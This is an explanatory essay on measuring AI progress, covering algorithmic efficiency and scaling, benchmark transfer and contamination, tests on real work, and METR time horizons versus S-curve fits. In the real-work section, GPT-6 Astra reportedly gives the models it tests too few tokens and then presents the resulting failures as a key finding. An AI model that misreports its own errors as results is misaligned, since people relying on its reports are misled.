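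Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs (the recurrent networks common before transformers), reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a 21.7-fold reduction. After adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of only about 76-fold.

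They argue that much of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. Suppose the reducible loss falls as *C*^(−*a*) with an old method and as *C*^(−*b*) with a new one, where *C* is compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match a new model trained with compute *C*, the old method needs *M* times as much, where

*M* = *k* × *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

and *k* is a constant. If the exponents were equal, the saving *M* would be the same at every scale. If *b* is a quarter larger than *a*, *M* grows 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Developers who enlarge their training runs by a constant factor every year would then see efficiency rise exponentially compared with the old method, even if nobody invented anything new.

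Their experiments with LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters showed this pattern. The transformers needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and the table shows the results.

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
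| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The result is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate. But the first two changes, which make up 88% of the total, depend on scale, and at 10^16 operations the total saving might be only 20-fold.

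The measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so the second comparison shows no progress after the initial gain.

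The direction of the effect is more believable than the factor of 352, which depends on a long extrapolation. According to Ho's essay, the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the lines have to extend over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that better tuning might narrow the gap.

### Evidence from small models

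The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, measures progress at a constant scale. Entrants train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed set of text. The fastest run on eight Nvidia H100 chips holds the record. The records imply that reaching this loss took about one-thirtieth as many operations in 2026 as it did with GPT-2-style training in 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 17 months, roughly half the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated.

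This fits the view that progress is slower at a fixed scale. The speedrun's improvements also save about as much in a 1.5-billion-parameter model as in the small one, which suggests that few of them depend on scale. But for 2019 to 2023, Gundlach's experiments would predict only a 2.9-fold gain, while the speedrun records imply a 6.8-fold gain. Entrants also tune their code for this one target, and the fixed text rules out gains from better data.

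Those gains may be large. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they overstate the combined gain, as in Gundlach's experiments. Patel and Han warn that larger models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too.

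Efficiency figures can also leave out the main value of a new design. Patel and Han argue that many changes to models mattered because they made very large training runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long inputs, for which the original transformer needed so much memory that the processors would have been almost idle. Later designs needed much less memory, but a comparison of small models on short texts would show little of their benefit.

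### Replies to the scale argument

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach's paper may underestimate how much of the past gain depended on scale. Gundlach's paper assumes that mixture-of-experts designs cut compute by a factor of two at any scale. Forethought cites two other studies in which the saving grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20.

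Forethought also calculates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of the gain would still have come from the switch to transformers. The figures it uses seem to come from an earlier version of the paper.

Ho accepts that scale matters but expects that better data also explains much of the progress. Ho cites as evidence a year in which models improved without much growth in training compute. Ho's best guess is that efficiency, including gains from post-training, rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

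Ho also takes seriously Parker Whitfill's criticism of the original eight-month estimate. The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date, which is clearly false. If laboratories with better methods also tend to train larger models, for example, the formula can attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a fivefold yearly gain for Meta's LLaMA models, but it had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale, so it assumes they do not. None of these estimates is precise enough to show how fast efficiency would improve if compute stopped growing.

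### What if the inputs stop growing?

A forecast from a trend by date holds only if the inputs behind the trend keep growing. In the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the reducible loss halves every 1.4 years.

The dispute over scale makes little difference to a forecast while compute keeps growing. If compute stops growing, the halving time rises to 3.5 years if efficiency still improves threefold a year, and to about eight years if efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year, as in the speedrun.

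Forethought argues that larger training runs may make new methods possible, so past progress at a fixed small scale could be a poor guide to future progress at a fixed large one. Researchers might still have many improvements to find after compute stops growing. Mertens and colleagues, however, expect progress at the frontier to slow significantly if compute growth slows.

### Limits on chips, time, money and power

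Chip supply is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. The largest runs can keep growing fivefold a year only if they take a rising share of the world's chips, last longer or use the chips more efficiently. Supply can jump in the short term. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of two million H100s.

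Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several sites.

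Both options require a lot of money and electricity. A data centre that Epoch AI once listed as the world's largest has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion to build. If the cost of the largest site tripled every year from that level, it would approach $1 trillion within three years.

### Limits on data

Good text is finite, and a common rule is that training on it up to four times is worthwhile. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that this rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on roughly the amount of text that Hoffmann recommended. Its fitted law gives fewer passes for larger models or for more tokens per parameter, so repetition helps least when developers need the most text.

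Developers also generate synthetic text with other models. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, but they warn that if it works poorly, pretraining could lose its main source of progress, because filtering the same web pages again brings limited gains. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a more extreme case where AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates. It concludes that a data shortage would slow the acceleration but probably not stop it.

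## Do gains on a benchmark carry over to work outside it?

Gains on a benchmark carry over only partly to work outside it. Image networks that scored higher on ImageNet mostly also scored higher on new pictures of the same kind, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. On some specialised pictures, networks with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently do better. Language models that lead on benchmarks can also do poorly on practical tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

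### From a score to a decision

A company that adopts an AI system because of a test score makes several inferences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) draws on the theory of psychological testing to set out conditions that would justify each one.

| Inference from the score | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| The system would do as well on new items of the same kind | The test items had no influence on the system, come at random from one population and are numerous enough |
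| It would do as well on other tests of the same task | Results hold up with other data and categories, and one scoring rule is informative about others |
| It is good at the task itself, such as recognising images | The problem, the data and the scoring rule capture what the task involves |
| People should use it for a given purpose | The decision reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

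Each inference depends on the ones above it, so a weakness in an early one weakens all those that follow. One weakness is ImageNet's top-5 rule, which counts an answer as correct if any of a program's five guesses matches the label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

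Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates do not carry over to image classification in general, but that the ranking of models mostly does. A ranking is enough to choose between two designs, but not to support an exponential trend, because it doesn't show how much better the later systems are.

### The rebuilt ImageNet

The best evidence on the first inference comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals, uploaded in about the same years. They gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions as ImageNet's makers had. Then they tested dozens of existing networks on both sets. A network's new top-1 accuracy followed its old accuracy closely:

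new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which wiped out about five years of progress.

The results suggest that overfitting was not the main cause of the drop, even though researchers had spent years adjusting networks to do well on the original pictures. Overfitting should have hurt later networks most, since they came after more rounds of adjustment, but AlexNet lost 12.5 points and PNASNet, the best network tested, lost 10.7. The order of the networks also hardly changed. Chance can't explain the drop either, because with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by only about one point. Recht and colleagues accept that they could not rule out overfitting that inflated every network's score by the same amount.

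They describe the later networks as more robust, but whether that holds depends on the scale used. The table shows their results on the scales from the first section.

| Test set | AlexNet | PNASNet | Gain in points | Error divided by | Rise in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures | 56.5% | 82.9% | 26.4 | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| New pictures | 44.0% | 72.2% | 28.2 | 2.0 | 1.20 |

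Progress was slightly faster on the new pictures when measured in percentage points. But an exponential trend describes the ratio of errors, and by that measure progress was slower on the new pictures, with a halving time between these two networks about a third longer. The improvement was real on both sets, but the rate measured on the original pictures was partly specific to them.

A simple model from the same paper shows how a harder test can produce this pattern without any overfitting. Each network has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network's accuracy is then

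Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-curve much like the logistic. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, a network with a skill of 0 scores 50% and one with a skill of 1.41 scores 84%. Raise μ to 0.5 and they score 36% and 74%. The stronger network loses 10 points and the weaker one 14, although the test became harder by the same amount for both.

To investigate why the new pictures were harder, Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool. They had recorded the share of workers who selected each picture as an example of its category, and they removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three sets by hand.

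| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers selecting a picture | Change in top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the original set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% selected the picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Excluding AlexNet and similarly weak designs, the scores of the convolutional networks tested also spanned about 14 points, so a choice that most readers of the paper would not notice made as much difference as several years of research.

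The top row is odd, because workers selected 71% of the original pictures on average, so the new set should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical error in the matching. Suppose half of all people would select a picture, but seven of the ten workers who see it select it. Its measured share is then 70%, though its true share is 50%. Raw search results contain many doubtful pictures, so many are overestimated in this way, and the new set ends up harder than its measured shares suggest. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5, so overfitting can explain little of the drop.

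### Pictures from other sources

New Flickr pictures are an easy test of whether gains carry over. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues, who retrained 16 ImageNet networks on other image collections and found that the better ImageNet networks almost always did better on those collections too. They also cite ImageNot, an alternative to ImageNet built from different data. Six learning methods that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot.

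In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as sorting pictures from wildlife cameras or satellites. On several of the six, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better. For some tasks, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) helped when a better network design did not.

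The studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of pictures. Most of the datasets researchers use to compare networks come from the web, like ImageNet, and show things people chose to photograph. A wildlife camera takes pictures automatically, often in poor light. The claim that rankings carry over therefore seems sound for web photographs but doubtful for many valuable uses of image recognition.

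### Did models see the MMLU questions in advance?

With language models, the first inference can fail for a simpler reason. The models train on much of the public web, and MMLU's questions came from free websites, so a model may have seen a question together with its answer. Researchers call this contamination and look for it in three main ways.

A developer can search the training data for the test questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character stretches from each question, looked for exact matches, and flagged fewer than 1% of MMLU's questions. If that count was right, memorised answers could have added at most a point to GPT-4's score of 86.4%. But exact matching misses reworded copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a model with only 13 billion parameters on paraphrased test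 questions, and it performed about as well as GPT-4.

Outsiders can't see the training data, but they can test a model's memory. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hid one of the wrong options in an MMLU question and asked the model to fill it in. ChatGPT reproduced the exact wording 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's search unless the search missed many copies or GPT-4 could work out many options from the other three. Even if a model recognises a question, it may not have needed to remember the answer to get it right.

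The most direct method is to test models on new questions, as Recht's team did with new pictures. MMLU-CF, a replacement for MMLU that Microsoft researchers released in 2024, rewords questions, reorders options and sometimes replaces an option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88% on MMLU. At best, that gap is an upper bound on the effect of contamination, because the new questions come from other sources and the changed options make some of them harder. The gap could therefore have the same kind of cause as most of the drop on ImageNet.

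*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on the GSM8K math word problems with scores on newly written problems of similar difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but most of the leading models showed little sign of inflated GSM8K scores.

Inflation would distort the shape of the MMLU curve if it grew over time, but a constant two points would raise the whole curve without changing its slope. The arithmetic results are mildly reassuring because the leading models, which define the state-of-the-art curve, were not the worst affected.

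### Real work

Even an uncontaminated MMLU score measures only performance on exam questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that attributing a general ability to a language model also requires a theory of what that ability is and how it relates to others. Psychologists have spent decades developing such theories for people, but nobody knows whether the theories apply to language models. A person who passes a law exam can usually read a file and notice that a page is missing, but the same score from a model is weaker evidence that it can.

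Testing models on real jobs avoids some of these inferences. Epoch AI has argued for regularly testing AI on tasks from people's own jobs, partly because its benchmarks were all running into the same bottlenecks. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried this, and the AI systems failed every task. Epoch AI then assembled a larger set of tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and research planning, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff.

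In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch AI's capability index, so a lead on benchmarks did not mean that a model could do this work as well as an employee.

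The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer had made a simple one.

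Models may be meeting the easy criteria first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The score is also a poor guide to how often the work needs no correction. If a task had ten criteria and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. A modest rise in the average could then bring a large rise in complete successes, as with the ten-step task in the section on loss.

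The way Epoch AI selected the tasks also partly explains why no model passed any of them. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always look too hard for models. The tasks also come from one research organisation, whose own staff set the standard.

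Measured success depends heavily on the pass mark. *Fortune* (2026) describes an MIT study that graded AI work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits. Models from late 2025 reached that level on roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of a 9, "superior", never exceeded 50%. This does not justify *Fortune*'s inference that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that need precision or many steps, because plenty of paid work is not superior either.

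Whole projects have been harder for AI agents. A reader's comment on the October post cites the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects. The best agent automated 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but the reasons for failure are more informative. About 46% of the failures were work below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or unusable files, problems that a multiple-choice test would not detect.

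### Growing use

People are nevertheless using AI much more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in their papers, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as they acknowledge using specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

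Use has therefore grown proportionally faster than most benchmark scores could, since a score of 65% can't double. But the comparison is weak evidence about ability, because use can also grow when AI gets cheaper, and Stewart reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Capacity to run agents is also a measure of supply, which may grow faster than the benefit people get from it.

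Use of AI can also grow quickly while models fail every task by an employer's standard. If a report takes an analyst an hour to write, and checking and repairing an AI draft takes 35 minutes, the analyst saves 25 minutes even though Epoch AI would count the draft as a failure. Hong and colleagues suggest that the economic effect lags behind benchmark scores because such drafts still need a person, and they expect a much larger effect as models pass the full standard on more tasks. Similarly, a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications* says that progress on benchmarks designed to measure economic value will probably go along with usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole job.

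## Are newer, open-ended measures of AI ability growing exponentially or along an S-curve?

So far, an exponential fits these measures better. The length of software task that the best models can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. The best-known S-curve fitted to this data has its midpoint in June 2025, and within months new models scored well above its ceiling. A later slowdown is still possible, because an exponential and an S-curve look nearly the same until the S-curve bends. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks whose results a computer can check, and models do worse on work that requires judgement.

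### METR's time horizon

To measure time horizons, METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which Ge and colleagues write as

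*p* = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)).

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, because the bracket is zero when *t* = *h*.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.8. It would complete 75% of 30-minute tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 21 minutes or less.

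The hours describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having a 50% chance at each. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest.

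In March 2025, METR plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and got nearly a straight line, which accounted for 98% of the variation and showed the horizon doubling every seven months since 2019. The 2026 estimate from the larger set of tasks is only slightly faster, at 196 days. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled about every four months. In November 2026, METR released a new version with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

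| Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold |

### How reliable are the hours?

The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, even though some of these times come from one or two people and others are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

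The trend is more reliable than its individual points because doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the slope unchanged. The slope would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR caused such a difference by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with the others, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

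The measurements are weakest for long tasks. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the set that METR introduced in January 2026 had measured human times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November version should help, but many of their human times are also estimates.

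### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so the record can continue when any one of them saturates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best match all the known scores together. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both.

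In that version, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave these predictions unchanged, so the index has no true zero. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though no model had changed. A single number also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, tend to do better on programming tests than their index scores predict, and worse on tests with pictures.

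The table puts the two measures side by side. The ECI values are from Epoch AI, which used data from 1 September 2026.

| Released | Model | ECI | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | About 12 hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | |

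GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same index, but Opus's horizon is about twice as long. That could reflect Claude's strength in programming or noise in the horizon estimates.

The ECI has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models in September 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially. These are two descriptions of much the same progress. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" fitted a formula that converts one into the other,

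time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58),

using about 60% of the models that had both measurements. The relationship between the two was close overall (*R*² = 0.85). Because capability is in the exponent, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Capability on the original scale was rising by 0.55 a year, which corresponds to a 7.6-fold longer horizon every year, or a doubling every four months.

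Neither measure can therefore settle whether ability itself grows linearly or exponentially, but both can show whether progress is keeping to its earlier pace. A slowdown would bend the graphs of ECI and of the logarithm of the time horizon downwards, and an acceleration would bend them upwards.

### Would a 5,000-fold longer horizon mean 5,000 times the capability?

The first section mentioned a 2026 projection that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. That figure matches a horizon that doubles every seven months. A factor of 5,000 is about 12.3 doublings, which would take 86 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2030.

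It may turn out too cautious as a forecast of the time horizon. The conversion formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes, and 5,000 times that is about eight 40-hour weeks. If GPT-6 Astra has already reached one week, getting to eight would take only three more doublings, or less than a year at the latest pace.

But a task that is 5,000 times longer isn't 5,000 times harder. Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are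 tenfold increases.

The projected increase looks much smaller in other units. By the conversion formula, a 5,000-fold longer horizon corresponds to a rise of 2.3 in capability on the original scale. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.05, so the projection amounts to a little over two steps of that size, starting from GPT-4. That is a large and perhaps alarming change. But if capability were proportional to horizon length, GPT-5 would be dozens of times more capable than GPT-4, and few people who have used both would say it is.

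A longer horizon is also weak evidence of how much work a model can do. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. It uses "long task" to mean one where each step depends on the last, such as finding a fault in a complex program.

### Why the early part of an S-curve looks exponential

A logistic curve with a ceiling *K* can be written as the exponential it starts out on, divided by a correction:

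logistic = exponential/(1 + exponential/*K*).

While the exponential is far below *K*, the correction factor is close to 1. The table compares an exponential with a logistic curve whose ceiling is 100 hours.

| Stage | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 doublings before the inflection | 3.1 hours | 3.0 hours | 3% |
| 3 doublings before | 12.5 hours | 11.1 hours | 11% |
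| 1 doubling before | 50 hours | 33 hours | 33% |
| At the inflection | 100 hours | 50 hours | 50% |
| 1 doubling after | 200 hours | 67 hours | 67% |
| 2 doublings after | 400 hours | 80 hours | 80% |

Three doublings before the inflection, the S-curve is 11% below the exponential. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it. Even at the inflection, one measurement that uncertain would not be enough to distinguish the curves. Showing the bend would take measurements of several models in a row.

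The ceiling is even harder to estimate in advance. When the exponential reaches 12.5 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is at 12.3 and one with a ceiling of 100 is at 11.1. A 10% difference in the data therefore separates two forecasts whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten. METR cites this instability as one reason it doesn't fit a logistic trend to its horizons. Its other reason, that growth shows no sign of slowing, is weaker, because the early part of an S-curve shows no sign of slowing either.

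### The S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had reported that such a fit puts the inflection point far in the future, but theirs put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. They argued that a coming plateau was as well supported as continued exponential growth.

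They also proposed a reason for one. In their model, ability is the product of separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. The horizon of a model released on date *d* is

*h* = γ₁ × *b*(*d*) × (1 + γ₂ × *r*(*d*)),

where *b* stands for the underlying language model, *r* for its training in reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, *r* is zero. Growth can look exponential for years because a new technology takes off just as an older one levels off. The fit put the inflection for base models in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would then level off.

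Their theorem concerns a simplified version with *k* technologies whose inflections are evenly spaced:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α), with α of at least 2.

Before the first inflection, every factor grows exponentially, so the product grows as e^(*kx*). After each inflection, one fewer factor contributes to this exponential growth. With three technologies, ability first multiplies by about 20 (e³) per unit of time, then by 7.4, then by 2.7. After the last inflection, ability is at least a quarter of its maximum, so it can at most quadruple.

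The theorem is correct, but it takes the number of technologies as given, and the main dispute is whether more are coming. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to people who know the field. The simplified model also doesn't match the record very well. The logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downwards, so the model's proportional growth rate can only fall, whereas time horizons began doubling faster in 2024. The fuller model can produce an acceleration because its reasoning term starts from 1 instead of from almost nothing.

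### How they compared the curves

Ge and colleagues judged the fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps in minutes between the curve and each model's horizon. The last column converts that average back into minutes to show the typical error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two technologies, each an S-curve | 204 | 14 minutes |
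| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two technologies, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two technologies, each exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Squared error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A curve that misses a 160-minute horizon by 10% is off by 16 minutes, which adds 256 to the sum of squares, while missing a four-minute horizon by half adds only 4. The curve could miss GPT-2's horizon by a factor of ten with little effect on the total. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms, where equal percentage errors count equally, so a comparison in minutes favours a curve that follows the last few points closely. Those points covered less than a year, and almost any growth looks fairly straight over so short a period.

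The fit in the last row is oddly poor. The curve with two exponential technologies includes METR's single exponential as a limiting case, with γ₂ close to zero, so its best fit to the horizons can't be worse than METR's. It came out about eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how they fitted the curves and is weak evidence about which shape is right.

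They admit most of this. Their curves have more parameters than METR's, and they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to. They call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted to different targets. They had not checked the assumption that the effects of different technologies multiply, and they modelled only two technologies. They say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

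### What later models scored

A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve passed close to the recent points, so the curve's ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours. METR had already published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the paper. Opus 4.6, released four days before the paper's date, reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in between, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

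The two-technology model held up longer, because it and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until July 2026. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about seven hours by that date. Both technologies would have been past their inflection points by then, so each could at most double its contribution, which puts the ceiling below 28 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, this forecast has failed too, though that figure comes from a new set of tasks and reached the public second-hand.

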